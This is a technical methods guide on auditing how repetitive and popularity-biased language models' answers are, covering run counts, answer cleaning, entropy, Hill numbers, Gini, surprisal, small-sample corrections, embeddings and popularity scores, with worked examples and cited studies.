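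The variance between runs is almost the same in both rows, so Gemini's answers to the gift question were not unusually erratic. The rows differ because the 250 questions prompted very different numbers of brands, while the five versions of the gift question, which asked about recipients such as a husband or a girlfriend, prompted similar numbers. Five runs are plenty for telling the 250 questions apart, since even one would reach the target. For the gift question, the formula gives about 56 runs, but that figure means little because the 95% interval for the reliability is 0.00 to 0.52. The versions may not differ at all in how many brands they prompt. The analysis did not compare brand names, so the versions could still differ in *which* brands they prompt.

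Comparing two conditions takes more runs than telling very different questions apart. Suppose an answer from one condition names more brands than an answer from the other about 74% of the time, ignoring ties. In Żatuchin's simulations, a standard test with five runs per condition detected a difference of this size only 15–19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs per condition.

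The paper calls for some caution. Its first version contained reliability figures from synthetic data, because the analysis code had replaced the real study files with generated ones. The second version discloses this, recalculates the results and withdraws the fixed numbers of runs that the first had recommended. Żatuchin is also the chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product for tracking brands in AI answers. All five datasets come from Żatuchin's earlier studies. The formula is better supported, since it comes from long-established measurement theory. Żatuchin also tested it on data from three other research teams, and its predictions held in 37 of 39 cases, though none of those data concerned brands.

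Ordinary sampling theory gives a more direct guide for a modal share. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for an answer with a true share of 50%, and the chance of missing an answer that the model gives 5% of the time.

| Runs | Margin for a 50% share | Chance of missing a 5% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±35 points | 66% |
| 20 | ±22 points | 36% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | under 1% |

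Eight runs per model were enough for the census because it pooled about 840 answers per category. They are weak evidence of one model's share in one category, but better evidence of strong habits. An earlier four-run version of the census found 144 cases in which a model kept giving an answer other than the panel's favourite. When Parikh asked those questions 20 more times, the models repeated their answers a median of 90% of the time.

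### Changes between dates

Developers update models, and hosting companies change how they run them, so answers from different months may not be comparable. The census found that answers changed little over about three months. For 41 models, the July answers and the September–October answers differed by an average of 0.031 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Two random halves of the same answers differed by 0.028 bits, so nearly all the change could be chance. The most common answer changed in only two of 31 categories, gemstones and insects. *Butterfly* replaced *ant* among the insects, as it did when Parikh asked for JSON, so a weak favourite seems to change easily when the conditions do.

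Answers can show real drift in longer series or on more sensitive questions. In one of the outside datasets that Żatuchin analysed, ChatGPT answered a political questionnaire 100 times. Answers changed between the first 50 rounds and the last 50 for 16% of the question-and-persona combinations, while the same test showed no change for politically neutral questions. It is sensible to collect all the answers within a few days and alternate between models, so that a change on one day does not affect only one of them. Repeating a few questions at a later date checks for drift directly.

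### Cleaning the replies and merging names

Raw replies include "Oak.", "oaks" and "Sure, here is one: Oak", which should all count as the same answer. Parikh used six steps in *Forty Questions*:

1. Remove reasoning text and leftover formatting.
2. Find the first line that contains an answer, skipping introductions. If the model corrects itself, use the correction.
3. Convert to lower case, remove punctuation and accents, and keep the last word, except in names such as "golden retriever".
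4. Discard failed replies, such as unfinished reasoning or a bare "Okay."
5. Merge spelling variants with a table that people have checked category by category.
6. Merge plurals with singulars.

After these steps, only 0.11% of replies had no usable answer, but failures can be concentrated in a few models. In the census, DeepSeek R1 failed on 7.8% of its runs, and some reasoning models reached their output limit before answering. A report should therefore give the failure rate for each model.

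Merging different names for the same answer raises measured concentration. If a model gives *T. rex* ten times and *tyrannosaurus* ten times, the modal share is 50% before merging and 100% after. Merging too freely overstates concentration, so Parikh kept *pine* apart from *pineapple* and *serenity* apart from *serendipity*. The census's table of variants hardly changed the ranking of models, but a mistake can still distort the results for a single category.

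Programs are more likely to miscount names in longer replies. One of Żatuchin's datasets originally listed the accounting firm EY as appearing in 2,912 of 3,750 answers (78%). The program had searched for the letters "ey" anywhere in the text, so words such as "they" and "money" would have counted. Matching whole words and checking capital letters and context cut the total to 437 (12%). In another dataset, 100 of the 117 supposed brand mentions by two models were the strings "away" and "ember", often inside longer words. An evaluator would quickly catch errors like these by reading fifty replies alongside the program's output.

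Exact matching does not work for jokes, proofs or story ideas, where the same answer can take many forms. Liu and colleagues used a second model to judge whether two answers were equivalent. The model agreed with human judgements on 79% of pairs in one test and 88% in another. At these error rates, small differences in the number of distinct answers are unreliable, and the evaluator should check a sample of the judgements by hand.

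### A plan for a small audit

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two assistants gives the narrower range of everyday examples, and how both compare with people. The evaluator uses a set of human category norms as the reference distribution.

| Part | Design | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 20 categories × 3 wordings × 10 runs × 2 models | 1,200 |
| List of ten instead of one answer | 5 categories × 1 wording × 10 runs × 2 models | 100 |
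| Reasoning switched the other way | 5 categories × 1 wording × 10 runs × 2 models | 100 |
| Repeat two weeks later | 5 categories × 1 wording × 10 runs × 2 models | 100 |

One of the three wordings should be the phrase used in the norms, and the others could be "Name a tree." and "Give an example of a tree." Each request starts a new conversation on the same host, with no system prompt and the default temperature and reasoning settings. The evaluator first collects a pilot of 300 answers, covering all three wordings for five categories, and uses it to write the merging table and find questions that fail. If the wording and settings stay the same afterwards, the pilot answers can count towards the main test.

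All 1,500 requests would cost $7.50 at Żatuchin's estimate of half a cent each, although long reasoning could raise the price. Short answers from open models can be far cheaper. Parikh's check of hosted services used 36,918 requests and cost $7.20. The time needed to read and merge the answers is a bigger burden than the price.

The main test collects 30 answers per category from each model. A modal share near 60% has a margin of error of about 18 points in one category, and more if different wordings of the question tend to produce different answers. The average over the 20 categories has a margin of about 4 points, so the conclusion should rest on that average. Both models need the same number of runs because small samples inflate the modal share. For example, a model that never repeated itself would still score 10% in ten runs.

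An evaluator who cares about only one category should distribute the requests differently, for example by using five wordings with 20 runs each. That would give 100 answers per model, and about 80 answers are needed to reliably tell a modal share of 60% from one of 80%.

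## Calculating how concentrated the answers are

Once the replies are clean, an evaluator has a list of answers with a count for each, and there are many ways to turn that list into one number. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, examined 188 papers that measured diversity and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names. They distinguish variety (how many different answers there are), balance (how evenly the replies are spread over them) and disparity (how much the answers differ from one another). Measures calculated from counts reflect only variety and balance, so *oak*, *maple* and *birch* get the same score as *oak*, *palm* and *baobab* if the counts match, even though the trees in the second set differ more.

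Suppose two models each answer "Name a tree" 100 times, and an agreed list contains 50 valid trees. Model A gives *oak* 90 times, *maple* 5, *pine* 3, and *birch* and *willow* once each. Model B gives *oak* 40 times, *maple* 20, *pine* 15, *birch* 10, *willow* 5, *elm* 4, *ash* 3, *beech* 2 and *cedar* once.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 90% | 40% |
| Number of different answers | 5 | 9 |
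| Shannon entropy (nats) | 0.44 | 1.71 |
| Effective number of answers, from entropy | 1.56 | 5.54 |
| Simpson concentration | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Effective number of answers, from Simpson | 1.23 | 4.20 |
| Gini coefficient over the trees named | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Gini coefficient over all 50 trees | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Coverage of the 50 trees | 10% | 18% |

### Shares, entropy and the effective number

Let $p_i$ be the share of replies that give answer $i$. The modal share, which is the largest $p_i$, is the easiest measure to explain, but it doesn't show how the remaining replies are divided. A model that gave 90 oaks and 10 maples would have the same modal share as model A. The number of different answers doesn't depend on their shares, so model A would still score 5 if it named each of its five trees 20 times.

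Shannon entropy uses all the shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is the average surprise of a reply, where surprise is $-\ln p_i$. Surprise is small for a common answer and large for a rare one. In model A, *oak* contributes 0.09 to the total and the four rarer trees contribute 0.35. Ten replies out of a hundred therefore account for almost 80% of the entropy, which makes the measure sensitive to rare answers and to mistakes in counting them. A report also has to state the unit, because natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits. An entropy of 0.44 nats equals 0.64 bits.

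Entropy is awkward to compare between models because it doesn't rise in proportion to variety. An even spread over 10 trees has an entropy of 2.30 nats, and an even spread over 20 has 3.00, only 30% more. Wright and colleagues avoided this by using the exponential of entropy, $e^H$, as their effective number, which is 20 for an even spread over 20 trees. Model A's output is as varied as 1.56 equally common answers and model B's as varied as 5.54, so model B is about 3.6 times as varied.

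The effective number should be reported with the modal share, because very different sets of answers can have the same effective number. A model that gave 84 oaks and 16 maples would score 1.55, almost the same as model A. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and recorded what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. Much of that variety came from 132 replies that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 replies that settled on one, the effective number was 1.86 and the river's share was 85.1%. The way replies with several metaphors were counted changed the effective number by a factor of more than three, but changed the river's share by less than five percentage points.

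### Simpson concentration and the Hill numbers

Simpson concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

As *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) explains, the sum of squared shares is the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same species. Economists call it the Herfindahl index. For model A, two random replies match 81% of the time. Squaring gives rare answers almost no weight, since *oak* contributes 0.81 and the other four trees together add less than 0.004. Errors among rare answers therefore barely affect the measure, but it cannot show whether a model has a long tail of them.

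Dividing 1 by Simpson concentration also gives an effective number of answers, 1.23 for model A. Both effective numbers belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ sets how much weight common answers get. At order 0, the formula counts the different answers. At order 1 (taken as a limit), it gives the exponential of entropy, and at order 2 it gives the inverse of Simpson concentration. As $q$ grows, the result approaches 1 divided by the modal share. Model A scores 5, 1.56 and 1.23 at orders 0, 1 and 2, and its score approaches 1.11 as $q$ grows. The term "effective number" is therefore ambiguous unless the report gives the order.

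Model B scores higher than model A at every order, but the ranking of two models can depend on the order chosen. For example, a model that split its answers evenly between *oak* and *maple* would score 2 at every order. It would have fewer different answers than model A but a higher effective number, so an evaluator would have to decide whether breadth or dominance mattered more.

### The Gini coefficient and coverage

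The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the replies are distributed among $k$ items. With the counts $x_1$ to $x_k$ in order from smallest to largest,

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,x_i}{k\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i} - \frac{k+1}{k}$$

The coefficient depends heavily on which items are on the list. Model A named five trees, with counts of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 90, which give a coefficient of 0.73. Using the full list of 50 valid trees adds 45 counts of zero and raises the coefficient to 0.97. Both figures are correct, but neither is useful for comparison unless the report specifies which list was used.

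Counting only the items named can give absurd results. A model that always answered *oak* would have a Gini coefficient of 0, because a list of one item has no inequality. Over the full list of 50 trees, it would score 0.98. Some researchers divide entropy by its largest possible value to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure has the same problem, since Model A scores 0.27 over five trees and 0.11 over 50.

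Calculating Gini over the full list is better for measuring which trees get left out, although it pushes most scores towards 1. Models A and B have similar scores, 0.97 and 0.92, because both leave most of the list unnamed. Coverage, the fraction of the list named at least once, shows this more plainly (10% and 18%). However, it counts a tree named once the same as one named 90 times, so coverage and Gini work best together.

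The Gini coefficient also depends on how an evaluator combines questions. Żatuchin calculated it for brand recommendations in two ways. The first pooled all mentions, which gives more weight to questions that prompt more brands. The second took each brand's share of the mentions within each question and averaged those shares across questions. Gemini scored 0.20 with pooling and 0.69 with averaging, which moved it from the least concentrated of three models to the most. The table containing these figures was not recalculated for the corrected version of the paper, and a jump this large needs checking before anyone relies on it.

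Reporting many of these measures can be redundant. In the gift-recommendation data that Żatuchin reanalysed, Gini and entropy ranked 15 combinations of model and question in nearly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.99), so either would have been enough.

### Surprisal against other models

The measures so far describe one set of answers on its own. Parikh's surprisal score instead describes how unusual a model's answers are among those of other models:

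$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{c(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $c(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave, and $V$ is the number of different answers from all the models, including the one under test. The counts $c(a)$ and $N$ exclude the tested model's own answers because including them would make those answers look more common. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

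Suppose the other models' pooled answers matched model A's counts. An *oak* from model B would then score 0.26 bits, since its estimated probability would be (90 + 1)/(100 + 9), or 83%. A *maple* would score 4.2 bits, and a *cedar*, which isn't in the pool, would score 6.8. Model B's average would be 3.2 bits. High surprisal doesn't mean low concentration, since a model that always answered *cedar* would average 6.8 bits.

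In practice, variety and unusualness are related, because a model that varies its answers more will give unusual ones more often. Across the census, surprisal and the number of different answers per run had a correlation of 0.85. Parikh separated them by scoring only each model's most frequent answer in each category. WizardLM-2's surprisal fell from 3.04 bits to 1.95, so much of its originality came from varying its answers. Claude Fable 5's surprisal barely changed, from 1.76 to 1.81, because it gives the same unusual answers consistently.

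Parikh also reports the share of each model's answers that no other model gave. This share was 32% for Phi-4, which had the highest surprisal (5.30 bits), and rounded to 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest (1.00 bits). A model's surprisal score depends on which models are in the panel, so scores from different panels are not comparable.

### Why small samples understate variety

A small sample usually misses some of the rare answers, and the formulas treat a missing answer as one the model never gives. If model B's true probabilities matched its counts, ten replies would contain only 4.6 of its nine trees on average. The entropy would average 1.33 nats instead of 1.71, which corresponds to an effective number of 3.8 instead of 5.5.

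Unequal samples can therefore hide a real difference. On average, 100 replies from model A contain 4.2 different trees and ten replies from model B contain 4.6, so the two models would look about equally varied. The simplest correction is to draw ten replies at random from model A's hundred, count the different trees, and average over many draws. This gives 1.9 trees for model A, compared with 4.6 for model B. Ecologists call this method rarefaction. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applied it to the words in agents' messages, using 50 random draws of a common size for each run, which greatly weakened the link between entropy and sample size.

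Equal sample sizes are not always enough. Ten replies describe a repetitive model almost completely but may miss much of a varied one, so the comparison makes the two look more alike than they are. Wright and colleagues instead compared samples that were equally complete. The completeness of a sample is the share of the model's future replies that would repeat an answer already seen. (Ecologists call it sample coverage, which is different from coverage of a list.) With $f_1$ for the number of answers that appear exactly once, $f_2$ for the number that appear exactly twice and $n$ for the number of replies, the estimate is

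$$1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^2}{n\,\bigl(2f_2 + (n-1)f_1\bigr)}$$

Ten replies from model A might name oak nine times and maple once, which gives the sample an estimated completeness of 90%. Ten from model B might name oak five times, maple twice, and pine, birch and elm once each, which gives 72%. Wright and colleagues calculated this estimate for each model on a topic, then randomly removed claims from the more complete samples until every sample's estimate matched the lowest.

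An evaluator who cannot collect more answers can estimate the effect of the missing ones. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the Chao–Shen correction, which starts with a simpler estimate of completeness, $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}p_i \ln(\hat{C}p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}p_i)^n}$$

Multiplying each share by $\hat{C}$ leaves some probability for unseen answers. The denominator is the chance that an answer with that share would appear at least once in $n$ replies, so dividing by it gives more weight to answers that a sample could easily have missed. For the ten replies from model B above, the uncorrected effective number is 3.9 and the corrected one is 6.1. The true value is 5.5, so the corrected number is too high here but much closer. The correction fails when every reply is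 different, because $\hat{C}$ is then zero. When no answer appears exactly once, $\hat{C}$ is 1 and the shares don't change, so only the denominator can raise the estimate.

McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on five open models, comparing estimates from ten replies with a reference value from 100. On 131 questions with many acceptable answers, the correction reduced the mean squared error for every model, by 17% to 45%. No correction removes the problem entirely, because no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, as McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA*. In their simulations with ten observations, the methods with the least bias tended to vary most from sample to sample.

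Simpson concentration is an exception. With $n_i$ for the number of replies giving answer $i$, the formula

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

is unbiased for independent replies at any sample size above one. It compares pairs of different replies, while the ordinary formula also compares each reply with itself. For the ten replies from model B, the ordinary formula gives 0.32 and this one gives 0.24, which matches the true value.

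### Putting an interval around the result

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The evaluator draws 100 replies from model A's 100, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For model A, the interval is about 84% to 95% around the modal share of 90%, and roughly 1.2 to 1.9 around the effective number of 1.56.

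Bootstrap intervals for variety tend to be too low because resamples often miss rare answers and can't include a tree that model A never named. *Birch* and *willow*, for example, each appear once in the data, so each is missing from about 37% of the resamples. Applying a small-sample correction in each resample reduces this problem.

What to resample depends on the claim. Resampling replies works for a claim about how one model answers one question. A claim about everyday categories in general has to account for the other categories that could have been chosen, so Parikh resampled categories to get an interval for each model's surprisal. To compare groups of models, Parikh resampled the models within each group. The 90% interval for the average modal share was 63% to 66% for models from major labs and 53% to 61% for the rest. Wright and colleagues resampled their 155 topics.

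If a claim extends beyond the prompts tested, resampling only the replies makes the result look more certain than it is. In the gift data, Gemini named 11.3 brands per answer for male recipients and 12.9 for female ones. The 40 answers covered only four recipients: a husband, a boyfriend, a wife and a girlfriend. There are only six ways to label two of them male and two female, so a two-sided test that reshuffles those labels cannot produce a p-value below 1/3. Lowering that minimum would require more kinds of recipient rather than more runs.

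If conditions might change during collection, neighbouring replies may resemble one another. Żatuchin therefore recommends resampling blocks of consecutive replies instead of single ones.

### Deciding when two answers are the same

All these formulas need a rule for which replies count as the same answer. Exact matching is the most transparent rule for short answers, but it counts similar answers, such as *oak* and *red oak*, as different unless the merging table combines them.

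An embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates from a text, with the aim that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Evaluators usually compare two embeddings, $u$ and $v$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two replies' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The average distance between replies measures variety without requiring categories. Unlike the counts, it reflects how different the replies are from each other. It also works on essays and stories.

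Embeddings also respond to other features of the text. In a pilot for the census, Parikh measured how far apart models' free-form answers were, and Ernie 4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier in content. Parikh then read the replies and found that the distance came from wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie scored 1.38 bits, which put it in the more conventional half of the panel, and it gave no answer that was unique to it. It was also the most repetitive of the 105 models in the census, averaging only about 1.1 different answers in eight runs.

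Two answers that share a word can also have similar embeddings, even when the ideas are different. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) compares embedding scores with similarity scores from a language model acting as a judge. "Halo" and "Halo Effect in Marketing" received 1 from the judge and an embedding score of 3.54. "Pythia" and "Oracle of Delphi", which share no words, received 5 from the judge and an embedding score of 2.73.

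Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of replies. Similarity scores from whole-reply embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the replies sentence by sentence, using the same embedding program, raised the correlation to 0.61. The whole-reply scores did not correlate significantly with ratings of form, which depended most on whether the replies used lists. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form. So a high score is weak evidence that two replies make the same points, and researchers dispute how high it must be to count as convergence.

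*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared model replies averaging 2,337 characters with human replies averaging 585. To check whether length explained the gap between models and people, it cut every reply to 500 characters and repeated the analysis, and the gap barely changed. *More Is Not More* (2026) extracted the opinions from each reply before calculating embeddings, so that phrases such as "I agree with your point" would not affect the result.

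The number of different words in a reply also depends on its length. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compared models with 173 students on tasks about city tourism. The students wrote the shortest or nearly the shortest replies, which gives models an advantage on any measure that counts different words.

A model can also label the idea in each reply, so that the count-based measures can be applied to the labels. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to label the time metaphors this way. The results are easy to interpret, and a good labeller recognises the same idea in different words. But the labels depend on how finely the labeller is told to divide ideas, and mistakes in merging ideas distort the result just as mistakes in merging names do. Wright and colleagues grouped claims that implied each other, and estimated that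 their program missed 13.8% of claims that belonged in a group.

The choice of measure matters less for comparing averages than for judging single replies. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared scores from a model judge, embeddings and overlapping word sequences. Across 60 combinations of model, dataset and method, the judge's novelty scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those from embeddings, and both had a correlation of at least 0.72 with word overlap. The measures agreed less on individual outputs. An evaluator can use any of the three to rank prompting methods, but should read a reply before calling it original.

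### Which measures to report

Two or three measures are usually enough if the report also states the number of replies and the rule for merging answers. These measures don't capture whether the repeated answers are famous, so testing that requires separate popularity scores.

| Question | Measures to report | Also state |
|---|---|---|
| Does one answer dominate? | Modal share and Simpson concentration | Interval |
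| Is the model less varied than people or another model? | Modal share and effective number | Order, and how the samples were made comparable |
| Which valid items does the model leave out? | Coverage and Gini over the full list | The list and its length |
| Does the model answer as other models do? | Surprisal, share of answers no other model gave, and different answers per run | The models in the panel |
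| How varied are the ideas in longer replies? | Share of the most common idea and effective number of ideas | How often people agree with the labels |

With only about ten replies per question, the unbiased version of Simpson concentration is a safer choice than the effective number from entropy.

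## Testing whether the repeated answers are the popular ones

Concentration measures don't depend on which items are repeated. To test for popularity bias, an evaluator also has to give each item a popularity score and check whether the model's answers score higher than those in the reference distribution.

### Choosing a popularity score

| Popularity score | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
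| Wikipedia page views | People, places, works of art | Reflects what people look up, so everyday things may score low |
| Mentions in training text | Tracing a bias to its source in an open model | Most developers do not publish the text, and many words have several meanings |
| Sales, ratings or visits | Products, films, hotels | Differs between countries and years |
| Citations | Papers and researchers | Favours older papers and larger fields |

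Page views are usually the easiest measure of popularity to collect. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* uses Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024 to score the answer options in PopMCQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. The researchers found a page for more than 99% of the options and gave the rest a score of 0. They then divided each score by the highest in the same question. The most viewed option therefore always scores 1, even if it is obscure, so scores from different questions are not comparable.

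The researchers also checked whether page views reflect what models learn in training. For each of 22 open models, they compared the page views of names with the probability the model gave those names when it was not answering a question. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, with the highest value for the largest model. Page views therefore order names reasonably well. They probably work less well for everyday words, since few people look up familiar objects such as hammers in an encyclopedia.

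Counting mentions in the training text measures more directly what a model has seen, but it requires an open model and a lot of computing. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of the text used to train two Olmo models. The indexing took 16 machines seven days and used about 100 terabytes of storage. They also had GPT-4.1 discard ambiguous names, because a word like "us" can mean the United States but is usually a pronoun.

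### Turning scores into a measure of bias

Researchers who study recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, have measured popularity bias for decades. They use so many measures that *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) concludes that the field has no commonly established definition of it. An invented example, in which people and two models each give 100 answers to "Name a tree", shows how four of the simplest measures work.

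| Tree | Daily page views | People | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 1,000 | 30 | 80 | 4 |
| Maple | 600 | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| Pine | 400 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Willow | 200 | 15 | 4 | 80 |
| Hornbeam | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Models C and D have the same counts but for different trees, so every concentration measure that uses only counts gives them the same score. The popularity measures give them different scores.

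| Measure | People | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average popularity of the answers | 565 | 892 | 276 |
| Popularity lift over people | – | +58% | −51% |
| Long-tail share (willow and hornbeam) | 25% | 4% | 80% |
| Rank correlation between page views and number of answers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Popularity lift is the relative difference between the average popularity of the model's answers and that of the reference answers. With $f_i$ for the popularity score of item $i$, $m_i$ for its share of the model's answers and $r_i$ for its share in the reference,

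$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_i m_i f_i - \sum_i r_i f_i}{\sum_i r_i f_i}$$

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues defined lift for film recommendations in *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020). They compared the popularity of the films a system suggested with that of the films each user had already rated, measuring a film's popularity by the share of users who had rated it. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) uses the same measure. Lift is positive when the answers are more popular than the reference and negative when they are less popular.

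Lift depends on the reference. Model C's lift is 98% compared with an even spread over the five trees, but 28% compared with a spread in proportion to page views.

The long-tail share requires a cut-off between popular and unpopular items, which the evaluator should set before seeing the answers. The share can also be high when the answers are not varied, as with Model D, which scores 80% because it keeps repeating *willow*. *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking* (2019) therefore adds a measure of how many long-tail items appear at all. Here, each model gives one of the two long-tail items.

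The rank correlation shows whether better-known trees get more answers, but not whether they get too many. It is 1.0 for both people and model C, although model C names *oak* far more often than people do.

A single answer can also dominate average popularity, because a few items usually account for most of the views or sales. If one of model C's 80 oaks were replaced by a tree with 100,000 daily views, its average would jump from 892 to 1,882. In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) point out that in the most extreme distributions the average never reaches a stable value, however much data the evaluator collects. They also object that lift is asymmetric, since a rise in popularity from 0.5 to 1 counts as +100% but a fall from 1 to 0.5 counts as only −50%.

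Averaging the logarithms of the scores solves both problems. The one very popular tree would then raise model C's average by only about 5% when converted back to page views. On this scale, model C's answers are about 2.0 times as popular as people's, and model D's are about 0.57 times as popular. Zero has no logarithm, so items with no views need a small constant added to their scores.

### Do models know what is famous?

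Mozafari and colleagues tested whether a language model's judgements of popularity match its exposure to each entity in pretraining. They used 2,000 entities, divided equally among people, places, organisations, works of art and products. In one test, the model rated each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two entities. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each entity a strength $s$ so that entity $i$ is chosen over entity $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i + s_j)$.

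The 32-billion-parameter model's pairwise judgements had a rank correlation of 0.795 with exposure. The table gives this and the other correlations, each averaged over the five types of entity.

| Compared with pretraining exposure | All entities | Popular entities only | Rare entities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 7-billion model, ratings | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
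| 7-billion model, pairwise choices | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 32-billion model, ratings | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 32-billion model, pairwise choices | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The figures for all entities look stronger than they are because the test leaves out entities of middling fame. The researchers sampled 5,000 entities of each type but kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. A judge that could tell these two groups apart but ordered the entities within each group at random would still get a correlation of about 0.75, because three-quarters of the variance in rank lies between the groups. A score of 0.795 therefore requires little more than telling the groups apart.

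The correlations within each group are instead too low, because each group covers only a narrow range of fame. The 200 rarest entities of each type may differ by only a few mentions, which would make their order mostly noise. The researchers used only 400 entities per type because comparing all 5,000 would have taken about 750 million prompts instead of 4.8 million. A random 400 would have taken as many prompts and given a more representative correlation.

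Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. Their correlations do not quite test this, because all of them are with exposure and none compares the models' judgements directly with page views. The larger model's pairwise choices match exposure slightly better than page views do.

Judging fame is also different from giving examples. A model could rank oaks above hornbeams in popularity and still answer *hornbeam* when asked for a tree. So although the study shows that models have learned a lot about which things are famous, it does not show that fame determines the examples they give.

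### Word frequency and the winning answer

For each category, Parikh compared how often the answers given by any model in the census appear in general English. The modal answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the models picked answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer's average share would be 12%, compared with the 63% observed.

Frequency still has some influence. Within categories, more frequent words tended to get more answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 and a positive correlation in 82 of 95 categories. But the frequency of a category's most common answer was almost unrelated to its share of the answers (a correlation of 0.08).

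Parikh argues that the test favours the frequency explanation, partly because a word's count includes its other meanings. But other meanings could also make that explanation look weaker. The past tense of *rise* inflates the count for *rose*, the models' favourite flower, while the colour inflates the count for *orange*, a rival of *apple*. Counting only the relevant meaning might therefore raise or lower the 14. Other meanings seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 12% and 63%, and they hardly explain why the models prefer *carrot* to the more frequent word *potato*.

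### Reconciling the two results

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mozafari and colleagues compared very famous entities with very obscure ones, whereas most answers in the census are familiar words. Within their narrower groups, the larger model's correlations were 0.51 and 0.31, not far from Parikh's 0.30. The studies measured different quantities, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both results fit the idea that frequency helps determine which items a model is likely to give and has less effect on which of those it selects.

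Names may also behave differently from everyday words. How often a painter is mentioned is a fair measure of fame, but people write *potato* in recipes and on menus, and seldom as an example of a vegetable. General word counts don't separate these uses, so a better predictor might be how often a word appears as an example of its category, in phrases like "vegetables such as carrots".

Results from base models provide some support for this explanation. Parikh took the panel's top six or so answers in each category and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. It was the panel's most common answer in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Since base models already show the preference, it probably comes from patterns in the training text that simple word counts miss.

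Later training might then exaggerate the preference. This could help explain why the modal share is 63%, but not why the top answer usually isn't the most frequent word, because exaggerating a preference doesn't change which answer is most common.

Typicality could also help determine which answer a model repeats. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that the probabilities older language models gave to items were correlated with human typicality rankings in nearly all the categories tested. An evaluator could compare these explanations by checking whether general word counts, counts of the word as an example of its category, or typicality ratings best predict an open model's answers.

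### When the famous answer is wrong

Questions with a correct answer offer another test, because choosing a famous option can be a mistake. PopMCQ contains 12,210 questions, each with one correct and three wrong options. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers per question, and each version of the question uses three of them. The researchers measured popularity by page views. All three wrong options are more popular than the correct one in the "popular trap" version, less popular in the "reverse control", and picked at random in the baseline.

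The researchers calculated the rank correlation between whether a model's choice was correct and how popular that choice was. Across 22 open models, the correlation averaged −0.88 in the popular trap and +0.19 in the reverse control. They treat the strongly negative correlation as evidence that models prefer famous options.

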